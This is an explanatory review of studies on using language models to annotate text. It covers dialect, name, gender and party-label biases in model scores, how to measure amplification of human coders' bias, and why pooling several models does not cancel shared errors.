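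The experiment also had no human raters, so it can't show whether the models are more biased than the coders they would replace. People have this prejudice too. In a 2022 experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners found a Black speaker giving an alibi less trustworthy and more criminal when he used African American English. The names and dialect features tested on the models are all American, so the gaps may be a different size in, say, a citizens' assembly in Britain or India.

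### Why minority names made people look more hireable

Names had the opposite effect to dialect on hireability. All 19 models labelled people with Arab names hireable more often than people with white names, by 7.6 points on average, and 12 of these gaps were significant. Every model also labelled people with Black names hireable more often than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average, but none of these gaps was significant. On average, Asian names raised the rate by 3.0 points and Hispanic names made no difference. In field experiments with employers, applicants with minority names typically get fewer callbacks.

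Törnberg suggests that post-training is responsible. Anyone can check for hiring discrimination by swapping "Emily" for "Lakisha", so developers have a strong reason to train against it, and they may have overcorrected. Dialect is a less obvious cue, so the same training may not have addressed it.

Hofmann and colleagues found some support for this in older models. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of adjectives linked to African Americans by name rose from −0.2 to 1.0, while the favourability of those linked to the dialect rose only from −1.1 to −1.0.

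However, Törnberg tested models only after post-training, so the experiment can't show that post-training caused the reversal. The hypothesis also fits the results imperfectly. Discrimination against Black names is probably the best-known example of hiring bias, yet the gap for Arab names was more than twice as large, and Hispanic names showed no overcorrection. "Hireable" is also hard to interpret when the speaker has only mentioned liking quiet moments at home. Real job applications might produce a different pattern.

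### Stating an identity or revealing it through dialect

Hofmann and colleagues found that models made favourable associations with the group when the prompt named it, but unfavourable ones when the prompt used its dialect. German dialects show a different pattern. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and several from 2024. They paired 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, such as Bavarian, with standard German versions. The models had to divide adjectives between the two writers, or recommend one for a job as a psychiatrist and the other for a job as a farmworker. In a second version, the prompt stated only that one writer used a dialect, without any passages.

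Both versions produced bias on nearly every trait. Where the two differed significantly, naming the dialect had the stronger effect in 70% of the comparisons for adjectives and 88% for decisions. One possible explanation is that developers train models to avoid racial stereotypes but pay little attention to stereotypes about Bavarians. Another is that "writes in Bavarian dialect" describes how someone uses language, whereas "African American" describes a group of people. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

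On a scale where 1 is the maximum, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for linking German dialect passages to words like "uneducated". The model had to assign each adjective to one writer or the other, so even a slight preference could produce the maximum score if it was consistent. The score doesn't measure how many points a dialect speaker would lose on a scale from 1 to 5. Similarly, if a model has to pick the warmer of two equally warm conversations, a small preference about dialect could decide the outcome every time.

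The direction of a bias can also depend on how the researcher asks. Germans tend to see dialect speakers as friendlier than speakers of standard German. In 9 of the 14 significant results from the adjective task, the models showed the opposite bias, linking dialect to words such as "hostile". But in the decision task, the same models tended to match dialect writers with a chatty co-worker instead of a distant one, in line with the human stereotype. A researcher measuring warmth would need to test the exact prompt used in the study.

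Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models responded differently to a user's stated identity than to dialect, though the study measured the models' replies, not scores. When the prompt said that the user was Black, Gemma-3-12B failed to complete the task 7.5 percentage points more often than when it said the user was white. Writing the instructions in African American English almost eliminated this difference but made the replies somewhat more negative. A researcher who adds "the speaker is Black" to a prompt and finds no bias has therefore learned little about how the model treats dialect.

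### Prejudice or unfamiliar text

A model might give dialect speakers different scores simply because it is bad at predicting their sentences. Abdullah and Orji (2026) provide some evidence for this in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They gave ten open models 260 real tweets in African American English, along with versions in mainstream English, Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety used in education. They measured the probability the models assigned to adjectives describing the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate.

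On average, African American English made negative adjectives about 17% more probable than mainstream English did, and Nigerian Pidgin made them about 13% more probable. But these effects were only modestly larger than those of a meaningless change, such as describing one person as liking red and another as liking blue. Both dialects also made some pairs of opposite adjectives more probable, whereas a stereotype should make one more probable and the other less. African American English made both "dirty" and "clean" more probable for a roommate, and Nigerian Pidgin did the same for "loud" and "quiet".

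African American English was the hardest of the four varieties for the models to predict, followed by Nigerian Pidgin. The harder a variety was to predict, the more negative its associations tended to be. The correlation was 0.92, but this is weak evidence because it is based on only four varieties.

Nigerian Standard English was the easiest for the models to predict, and it made negative adjectives about 15% less probable than mainstream English did, so the models weren't penalising everything Nigerian. Abdullah and Orji attribute the difference to prestige. But a language model wrote the Nigerian versions, and the test models may have responded to the formal wording and not to any association with Nigeria.

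Other experiments suggest that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the bias. Bui and colleagues garbled standard German by randomly altering about half the words. Except on friendliness, the models showed less bias against the garbled text than against real dialect. Hofmann and colleagues likewise reported that a general aversion to non-standard text did not adequately explain their results.

Even if a model scores some speakers wrongly only because it has seen little of their dialect, the error still depends on who is speaking, which is a problem for a social scientist. Standardizing the spelling of a transcript probably won't solve it, because *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that sentence structure was the strongest trigger of models' preference for mainstream English.

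An older study seems to show much smaller dialect effects, but it doesn't contradict the 9-point toxicity gap in Törnberg's experiment. In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) had three small models rate toxicity in 60 language varieties, most of them produced by software. A model's accuracy in a dialect differed from its accuracy in the standard variety by only about 4 percentage points on average. However, the models agreed with human labels only about 49% of the time, so they made many errors in every variety. Accuracy can also stay the same when a model misses fewer insults but raises more false alarms, which would make dialect speakers look more toxic.

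### First language and gender

Real writing contains cues about the writer's background that no researcher inserted. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score about 5,600 essays by American school students on a scale from 1 to 6. In a separate session, GPT-4o guessed from each essay whether the student was a native English speaker.

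When GPT-4o correctly guessed whether a writer was a native speaker, its scores were further from the human scores for non-native speakers than for native speakers, by 0.21 points on average. When it guessed wrongly or was unsure, this difference almost disappeared. This doesn't show that recognising a non-native speaker made the model less fair, because the study didn't compare scores for the same text attributed to native and non-native speakers. The essays that are easiest to identify as non-native probably have the most unusual grammar, which could make them harder to score for other reasons. The 0.21 points are also a difference in the size of the errors, so they don't show whether the scores were too low. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study of GPT-4 that found no significant bias by first language.

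Gender seems to have smaller and less consistent effects. Yang and colleagues found minimal differences between boys and girls. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine models reviewed 252 machine learning papers with the author details swapped. Gemini and Llama models slightly favoured male names, while GPT-4o mini and Mistral slightly favoured female ones.

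*Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh, 2025) tested three 2024 models on 2,184 arguments from company earnings calls. Telling the models that the speaker was a man or a woman left most scores unchanged. Gemma 2 was the most uneven, raising more scores for men than for women. But the prompts also included a prejudiced sentence intended to provoke bias, so the changes can't be attributed to gender alone.

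Hiding names doesn't guarantee equal scores. Kousha and Thelwall analysed ChatGPT's quality scores for 89,744 research papers, based only on titles and abstracts. ChatGPT ranked papers with male first authors more favourably in 23 of 34 fields, relative to the average expert rating of the authors' departments. Most of the differences were small, and 13 were statistically significant, 11 of them in favour of men. Men and women may choose different topics and methods, so ChatGPT could be favouring certain kinds of research rather than men. The same problem could arise in a deliberation. If a model scores statistics higher than personal stories, and men cite more statistics, removing the speakers' names wouldn't close the gap.

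## Does the model amplify the bias of the human coders it replaces?

Human coders are biased too, so a biased model can still be an improvement. If coders rate a dialect as 10 points more hostile than it is and a model rates it as 5 points more hostile, switching to the model halves the error. The model makes things worse only if it amplifies the bias, meaning that its scores are more biased than a stated baseline. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models typically exaggerate bias relative to both their training data and the people who produced it. A model can amplify bias relative to one of these baselines but not the other.

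### Amplification of the training data

An early definition comes from image recognition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to label photographs with an activity and the gender of the person doing it. For each activity they calculated a share such as

women's share of cooking = images of women cooking / images of women or men cooking

Women were 66% of the people cooking according to the human labels in the training set, and 84% according to the model's labels for new images of the same kind. Across all activities, the model amplified the gender imbalance by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Only 46% of activities showed any amplification, but the average rose to 7.2 points for activities where one gender already made up more than 70% of the people in the training set. A second model, which labelled objects, had an average amplification of 3.6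 points.

A model can amplify bias in this way without any special prejudice, just by always picking the likelier label. When a photograph doesn't reveal the cook's gender, such a model will answer "woman" every time, since that is right for 66% of cooks. If it labels the clear photographs correctly and has to guess on the other 53%, it will report that 84% of the cooks are women (0.47 × 66% + 0.53 × 100%). Ambiguous remarks in a conversation could have the same effect, because researchers usually keep only a model's most likely label.

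*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on automated scoring of students who are learning English, defines amplification as a difference between two gaps:

amplification = gap between groups in the model's labels − gap between groups in the training labels

In the earlier example of groups A and B, the true labels had no gap and the model's labels had a gap of 8 points, so the amplification relative to the true labels is 8 points. But training labels may not be true. If human markers had unfairly marked down English learners, a model with zero amplification relative to their labels would have copied the unfairness.

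Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for a general-purpose model because they lack access to its training data. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) did so for a specialised model of medical text. The model's demographic associations contradicted its training text in 65.6% of cases, which the paper describes as amplification. But an association that contradicts the training text is better described as a new bias, since amplification would strengthen an association already there.

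Comparing a model's bias with the bias in its training data is the same as comparing it with the bias of human coders when the model learns from human answers to the same task. For example, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) examines whether image-captioning models write more biased captions than the human-written ones in their training data. A general-purpose model that scores a deliberation has mostly learned from text that nobody scored, so a social scientist needs to compare it with human coders directly.

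### Amplification of human coders' bias

Call the average change in score when a researcher adds an identity cue the cue's effect. Researchers can compare its effect on a model with its effect on people who score the same texts in two ways:

difference = effect on model scores − effect on human scores

ratio = effect on model scores / effect on human scores

If a dialect lowers human warmth ratings by 0.2 points and a model's by 0.5 points, the difference is 0.3 points and the ratio is 2.5. The difference is usually the safer measure of amplification because it is in the study's own units and still makes sense when the human effect is zero. The ratio can be huge when the human effect is tiny, and it is negative when the cue shifts human and model ratings in opposite directions.

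Neither measure should count a model's general severity, which is the same error whichever group a comment targets. *Rating the Raters* (2026) separates severity from group bias in hate-speech ratings. Its statistical model estimates each language model's overall severity and then a further adjustment for each targeted group, and only this adjustment measures group bias.

Most audits, including *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, can't measure amplification in this sense because nobody collected human scores for both versions of the text.

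Even with human scores, a researcher has to test whether a cue's effect on the model differs from its effect on people. The effect can be statistically significant for the model and not for people only because the human estimate is less precise. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared language models' labels for 1,265 news articles with those of the experts at AllSides, a site that rates political leaning. For three groups of topics, the emotional tone of the coverage had a significant effect on the left–right labels of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model that Chatterjee had further trained on ideology labels, but no significant effect on the experts' labels.

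Most of these effects were very small. A one-point change in tone, on a scale from −1 to 1, moved the model's label by at most 0.023 of the distance between "left" and "centre". The effect was larger among articles on foreign affairs, at about a tenth of a category. Chatterjee didn't alter the tone of any article, so other features of the text could explain the result. Still, the further-trained model was by far the most accurate of the three Chatterjee compared, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it.

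### An Austrian experiment with party labels

Researchers have run a better test on political text, giving people and models the same statements with the same cues. For *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and removed any sign of the party. They then randomly attributed each statement to one of four parties or to none, so a coder might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" or the same sentence without "Greens". Ten coders decided whether each statement was positive about immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear.

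The coders were more likely to code a statement as positive if it carried the Green label, and as negative if it carried the label of the far-right Freedom Party. The labels of the two mainstream parties had no detectable effect. Coders seemed to rely on the party label most when a statement was ambiguous.

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2023 or 2024. Each model labelled every statement with each of the four parties named as its source and with no party named. They repeated this ten times and kept the majority label.

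They analysed the results with an ordered logistic regression. This method assumes that a coder forms an impression of a statement somewhere between very negative and very positive, and that two cutoffs divide the impressions into negative, neutral and positive codes. The probability of a positive code is

P(positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(upper cutoff − party effect − statement effect))

The statement effect accounts for some statements being more positive than others regardless of the label. The table gives the estimated party effects, relative to no label. A positive number means the label made the codes more positive.

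| Party label | People, with statement effects | Models, with statement effects | Models, without statement effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 1.06 | 2.19 | 0.56 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.27 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | −0.09 | −0.37 | −0.09 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −0.80 | −2.77 | −0.72 |

In the second and third columns, the models appear to have reacted to every label more strongly than people did. Vallejo Vera and Driggers illustrate this with the Greens, whose label raised the probability of a positive code by 22 percentage points for people and by 45.6 points for the models. But they also report that in the regression without statement effects, the rise for the models was only 13.9 points. The main text of the published version, *LLMs as annotators* (2025), keeps the 13.9 figure and omits the comparison between 22 and 45.6.

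### Why one label can add both 14 and 46 points

Both figures for the models are correct, but they measure different things. The regression with statement effects describes a statement in the middle of the range. Its upper cutoff is 1.78, so without a label the models code such a statement as positive 14% of the time. The Green label adds 2.19, which raises this to 60%. The regression without statement effects describes the average over all 200 statements. Its upper cutoff is 0.33 and its Green effect is 0.56, so the label raises the share of positive codes from 42% to 56%.

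The average is much smaller because the label only slightly changes the chance of a positive code for most statements. Suppose the Green label adds the same 2.19 to the impression of each of three statements. The chance of a positive code might rise from 0.2% to 2.2% for a clearly anti-immigration statement, from 14% to 60% for the typical statement, and from 95% to 99% for a clearly welcoming one. The average rise is then only 17 percentage points.

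A social scientist who wants to know how much party labels would distort a dataset needs the average effect. The effect on a typical statement is more informative about how the models handle unclear cases, and it would be a poor guide to a dataset of mostly clear statements.

The models' 13.9 points and the human 22 also measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't show that the models were less biased. The human figure comes from a regression with statement effects, so it too describes a typical statement, whereas 13.9 should be compared with the average effect on people across all the statements. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer assigned the labels at random, so anyone with their data could estimate that average by comparing the shares of positive codes with the Green label and with no label. The human coefficient of 1.06 shows only that the average is below 26 points, the most that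 a coefficient of that size can raise the chance of a positive code for any statement. The average could be above or below 13.9.

### How much of the amplification claim survives

The coefficients are also hard to compare, because a logistic regression measures every effect relative to the random noise in the codes. If two coders' impressions shift by the same amount when they see a Green label, but one coder is half as erratic as the other, that coder's coefficient will be twice as large. The human codes came from ten people who often disagreed, while the model codes were majority votes over ten nearly identical runs, so some of the difference between 1.06 and 2.19 may reflect more consistent coding rather than a stronger reaction to the party.

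The table shows how much the unit of measurement can change. Adding statement effects explains variation that the simpler regression treats as noise. This makes all four of the models' coefficients about four times as large, even though the models' codes are the same in both columns.

One rough correction is to divide each coefficient by the distance between the two cutoffs, because noise scales both by the same factor. That distance is 3.22 for people and 4.17 for the models. After this correction, the models' reaction to the Green label is 1.6 times as strong as people's instead of 2.1 times, and their reaction to the Freedom Party label is 2.7 times as strong instead of 3.5. The correction assumes that people and models consider the same range of statements neutral, which is doubtful because GPT-4o used the neutral code more than any other coder.

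The result for the Social Democrats is more robust because the estimated human effect is zero, so a difference in units can't explain the models' estimate of 1.03. The models therefore probably reacted to a centrist label that people mostly ignored, though ten coders aren't enough to rule out a small human effect. The evidence for the People's Party is much weaker. The human and model estimates differ by 0.28, with a standard error of about 0.25, so chance could easily explain the gap.

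The models also seem to have used the party to settle unclear cases more systematically than people did. When the Social Democrats' label was added to statements that GPT-4o had coded as neutral, it changed 18% of them to positive and none to negative. Vallejo Vera and Driggers report that people changed neutral codes in both directions at similar rates, which looks more like inconsistency than bias.

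The experiment gives fairly good evidence that these four models relied on party labels more than the human coders did when a statement was ambiguous, but it doesn't establish that the models' codes for the whole dataset were twice as biased. In the published version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were 27 and 25 points more likely than people to code statements with the Freedom Party label as negative. They were also more negative than people when there was no label, so part of that gap may reflect a general tendency to code statements as negative, regardless of party.

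When Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to ignore the party, the labels still affected the codes. Asking the models to answer as an average or poorly informed citizen slightly increased the bias. But the effect depended on the topic. With another 200 statements from Austrian debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive issues, they found no systematic differences in the codes between party labels. The models seem to have relied on the label mainly when the party's position was well known.

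A party label can help a model interpret an ambiguous statement. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" could be a promise of help or a threat, and knowing the party makes the meaning clearer. This may be useful to a researcher who wants to know what a party meant. But if the study then compares the parties' positions on immigration, its results will partly reflect associations the model had already learned about those parties.

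### How a cutoff enlarges a small shift

The choice of cutoff can make a model appear to amplify human bias even when the model and people react identically to a dialect. Suppose hostility scores follow a normal distribution, and the dialect raises the scores from both people and the model by 0.2 standard deviations. A researcher labels any message that scores above a cutoff as hostile. The table shows the results for three cutoffs.

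| Cutoff | Hostile without the dialect | Hostile with the dialect | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the mean | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 points | 1.16 |
| 1 standard deviation above | 15.9% | 21.2% | 5.3 points | 1.34 |
| 2 standard deviations above | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 points | 1.58 |

With the strictest cutoff, a shift that would be hard to notice in the scores produces a 58% increase in messages labeled hostile. If human coders used the cutoff at the mean and the model used the strictest one, the model would look more biased by the ratio and less biased by the difference in percentage points. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the underlying shift is the same.

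The safest approach is to compare shifts in the original scores, measured in standard deviations, before applying any cutoff. If the data are categories from the start, the researcher can at least check whether the human coders and the model flag a similar share of messages when there is no cue.

In tests by Licht and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B's scores bunched on a few numbers. A model that scores this way behaves as if it had a cutoff. A cue that moves its score from 1 to 8 might have moved the score of a person who used the whole scale by half a point.

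### Biases that people and models do not share

Talk of amplification assumes that the model has the same bias as people, only more of it. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, provide some evidence against this. They used about 136,000 hate-speech labels from more than 8,000 people who had reported their age, gender, religion and other characteristics. For each combination of a group of annotators and a group that the posts targeted, they compared the annotators' labels with everyone else's labels for the same posts. They measured two things:

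intensity = (labels more hateful than others' − labels less hateful than others') / labels that differ

prevalence = labels that differ / all labels compared

An intensity of 1 means that the annotators always saw more hate when they disagreed with others, and −1 means that they always saw less. Prevalence measures how often they disagreed. For example, when labels differed on posts about gay people, transgender women nearly always saw more hate than other annotators (an intensity of 0.92), but the labels differed in only 16% of cases.

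The researchers then told Solar, an open model with 10.7 billion parameters, to answer as each of the human annotators, and had it label the same posts. The humans showed significant bias in 900 of 1,950 combinations, and the model in 65. In the 36 combinations where both showed significant bias, the intensity of human bias was almost uncorrelated with the intensity of model bias (−0.105). The correlation for prevalence was moderate, at 0.491. Three other small open models, including Llama 3 8B, gave similar results for intensity.

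The groups with the strongest human bias did not also have the strongest model bias in the same direction, as we would expect if the model had simply enlarged human biases. With only 36 cases, though, the true correlation between human and model bias for intensity could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.2.

A bigger limitation is that Giorgi and colleagues tested whether a model could imitate the biases of particular annotators, not whether it was itself biased in how it judged the people whose posts it read. The imitation was also weak, since Solar's labels changed little when its assigned identity changed. A model that is bad at imitating a conservative Christian can still have prejudices much like those of an ordinary coder.

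The German dialect tests by Bui and colleagues are a closer example. The models often reversed the human stereotype that dialect speakers are friendly. The ratio of model bias to human bias would be negative in those cases, and calling it amplification would hide the reversal. A researcher therefore can't predict a model's errors just by assuming a stronger version of a known human prejudice.

### When models judge better than people

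Whether a model improves on human coders also depends on which coders it replaces. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, compared models with communication experts and paid online workers. All three groups rated 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They rated 21 qualities, such as whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more.

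The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median agreement between experts was 0.58. A March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a median of 0.60 with the experts' middle rating, while online workers reached 0.33. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced ratings similar to Gemini's.

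The model generally did well where the experts agreed with one another and less well where they didn't. Its agreement was 0.86 on encouraging the other person to elaborate, which is easy to spot from questions in the text, but only 0.17 on dismissing the other person's emotions. This low agreement is a serious weakness for a study of respect, where dismissive remarks may be among the most important things to measure.

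Online workers gave more generous ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 qualities. They also interpreted some remarks very differently. One supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone has. Four online workers variously thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged elaboration, showed understanding and dismissed the emotions.

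But the experts may not have been right about how support feels to the person receiving it. In one of the datasets, people seeking support had rated the replies themselves, and the online workers came closer than the experts to those ratings on six of nine qualities. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the support seekers and the workers may just tend to give high ratings. Either way, a model that agrees with experts measures empathy as experts define it, which may not suit a study of whether people feel heard.

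None of these comparisons tests whether the ratings depend on the speaker's identity. A model could agree with experts better than online workers do and still rate women's support, or support in a particular dialect, too low. The results do show that "human coders" is too vague a baseline, because the same model could amplify bias when it replaces trained experts and reduce it when it replaces online workers.

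Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, argue that models can be the better judges of what other groups think. Researchers sometimes need to know, for example, what share of women would find a comment toxic. They can ask some women directly, or ask other people or a model to estimate the share. Amin and colleagues treat each approach as an estimate with an average squared error of

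error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

*k* is the number of answers averaged, *V* is how much single answers vary, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Collecting more answers shrinks only the last term. Because people's answers vary so much, the average of a few can be less accurate than one model answer, even if the model is somewhat biased.

The researchers tested this on 120 online comments, each of which at least 50 members of the relevant group had rated for toxicity. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings from women. The models were also more accurate than a single person's estimate of the views of women, men or non-binary people. People tended to underestimate how many members of a group would find a comment toxic, and were less accurate when estimating the views of a gender other than their own.

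Matching the average of three to five ratings is a low standard, however. If 30% of a group would call a comment toxic, the average of four yes-or-no answers has a typical error of about 23 percentage points. A model with the same accuracy is useful when a researcher can afford only a few coders, but it is far less accurate than a proper survey of the group. Running the same model many times won't help much, because its answers hardly vary and its bias remains. This doesn't settle whether combining different models would remove the bias.

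Post-training may be one reason the models' answers are both consistent and biased. Amin and colleagues compared versions of Ministral 3, a family of open models, before and after post-training. The post-trained versions' answers varied about a tenth as much but were generally more biased.

The advantage also shrinks for less common and more narrowly defined groups. On a separate set of conversations about safety, GPT-OSS 120B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, made steadily larger errors as the group became more specific, for example from college graduates to Black women with a college degree. Its errors were also generally larger for racial minorities than for white people. When Amin and colleagues tested how well people and models could predict the difference between men's and non-binary people's views of each comment, people did significantly better than most models. A model can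 estimate each group's views reasonably well and still get the gap between them wrong, and social scientists often want to measure that gap.

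## Does using several models remove the bias?

Running one model many times keeps its bias. Using several different models might work better, but only if they make different mistakes. For example, if one model marks a dialect down and another marks it up, the average of their scores could be close to right.

### When errors cancel

The formula that Amin and colleagues used for averaging several answers also works for several models. Suppose that each model's errors have variance σ² and that the errors of any two models have correlation *r*. Apart from bias, the error in the average score of *k* models then has variance

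σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

As the researcher adds models, this falls towards *r*σ² and no further, so it reaches zero only if the errors are independent.

The table shows the typical error of the average (the square root of the variance) when a single model is typically off by 1 point. The last column uses a correlation of 0.391, which *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found among nine language models.

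| Models averaged | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.63 |

The formula applies only to errors that average out to zero across passages. If three models score a dialect 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points too low, their average is 0.4 points too low, however many passages they score. Most of the 19 models in Törnberg's audit shifted their labels in the same direction for dialect, so pooling them would have kept the gap.

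Majority votes on categories work in a similar way. In the earlier example, a model wrongly flagged 5% of group A's harmless messages as hostile and 15% of group B's. Suppose nine models all have these error rates. If their false alarms are independent, a majority will wrongly flag only 0.6% of group B's harmless messages and almost none of group A's, so the false gap nearly disappears. If they all flag the same messages, the vote still wrongly flags 5% of group A's harmless messages and 15% of group B's.

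Taking a majority vote among models can widen the gap between dialects. If nine independent models each call a harmless message unprofessional 40% of the time in one dialect and 60% of the time in another, the majority will call it unprofessional 27% of the time in the first dialect and 73% in the second.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kohli's nine models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. Kohli converts the correlation between errors into a number of effective votes:

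effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model, Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. In a simulation where the models kept their own error rates but erred independently, the vote was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though a researcher needs human labels to know which model is best.

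Adding many more models hardly helps. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the same kinds of task and got between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often missed it because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.

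Human panels share errors too, but probably fewer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Three models whose errors correlate at 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent votes, compared with 2.1 for three people whose errors correlate at 0.2.

Some of these tasks have a clear right answer, unlike rating warmth or respect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to scoring a conversation. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, then subtracted human ratings from the models' ratings to get each model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65.

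That figure probably overstates how much the models had in common. Both calculations subtract the same human rating, so any mistake in that rating appears in both models' measured errors. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', the measured errors of two independent models would have a correlation of 0.5.

### Sixteen models rate mathematics lessons

The most relevant study for conversation research, *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), compares models with trained observers and with a later outcome. Hardy and Kim gave 16 models transcripts of mathematics lessons for American pupils aged about 9 to 11. The models included DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) and LearnLM, Google's model for education. The models rated seven aspects of teaching, such as how well the teacher managed behaviour, created a positive climate, or dealt with pupils' mistakes. Hardy and Kim tested each model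 with three prompts: a basic one, one asking for step-by-step reasoning, and one with more detail about the rating scale.

Trained and certified observers had already rated the same lessons from video. The researchers also had a value-added score for each teacher, which estimates how much the teacher's pupils gained on tests over a year compared with what their earlier results and backgrounds predicted.

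To compare two sets of ratings, Hardy and Kim used Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the lessons. For every pair of lessons, it checks whether both sources rank the same one higher:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / √(pairs untied in the first source × pairs untied in the second)

A τ of 1 means the orders match completely, and a τ of −1 means they are reversed. With no ties, a τ of 0.2 means the sources put 60% of pairs in the same order. Uniformly harsh scoring, or using only part of the scale, does not lower a model's τ as long as its order is right.

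The models' ratings were more closely related to one another than to the observers' ratings. Each model's ratings of different aspects of teaching were also more correlated than the observers' were, as if the models were partly rating a general impression of good teaching. This is a separate problem for researchers who want to distinguish, for example, warmth from clarity.

Teachers whose lessons the models rated higher often tended to have pupils with smaller learning gains. After Hardy and Kim adjusted the value-added scores for features of the class, school and teacher, the average τ was negative for all seven aspects, from −0.12 to −0.36. Models that agreed more with the observers did no better on this test, nor did models built for longer reasoning.

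### Why pooling strengthened the negative relationship

Hardy and Kim tried two ways of pooling models' ratings. One averaged the ratings, giving more weight to models that scored well on tests of teaching knowledge. The other kept only the lessons on which three models gave identical ratings. Neither improved the relationship between ratings and learning, and both often made it worse. For ratings of how teachers dealt with pupils' mistakes, the median τ fell from about −0.15 for single models to −0.28 for the weighted pools.

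Averaging can do this without adding any new error. For ordinary correlations, if each model's ratings have correlation *c* with learning and correlation *q* with one another, then

correlation of the average with learning = *c* / √((1 + (*k* − 1)*q*) / *k*)

The denominator is at most 1, so pooling strengthens the relationship in whichever direction it already runs. With nine models, a *c* of −0.15 and a *q* of 0.4, the average has a correlation of −0.22. Random noise in each model's ratings hides part of the pattern, and averaging reduces this noise but keeps what the models share. If the models shared a prejudice about dialect, pooling would make the scores look more reliable and the gap between the groups stand out more.

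### What the choice of model explains

Hardy and Kim also asked how much of the mismatch with learning a researcher could fix by changing the model or prompt. For every rating they calculated

error = (standardized rating − standardized learning gain)²

Hardy and Kim then split the variation in this error among the model, the prompt, the aspect of teaching, the lesson and every combination of these. The model alone accounted for 7% and the prompt for 2%. Adding their combinations with each other and with the aspect of teaching brings the total to 15%, which they say is the share that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for. The estimate for prompts is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0% to 58%, partly because they used only three.

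The models share only part of the other 85%. Much of the variation came from models making different errors on particular lessons, and these errors also depended on the prompt or the aspect of teaching. A researcher can't reliably remove such errors by switching models, because a model that does better on one lesson may do worse on the next. The parts common to every model and prompt made up only about 14% of the variation. That share rose to about 45% when the researchers kept track of whether each rating was too high or too low and included all seven aspects.

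The split also describes variation in the error, not its overall size. If all 16 models were equally wrong about every lesson, the choice of model would explain none of the variation, even if the errors were large enough to make the ratings useless.

### Is shared pretraining the cause?

Hardy and Kim suggest that the models make similar errors because they were trained on much of the same internet text, which contains very little real classroom talk. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing any model's training data. The small share they attributed to the choice of model is only weak evidence for this explanation, because the same analysis of human observers attributed 0% to the individual observer alone, and people have no common pretraining.

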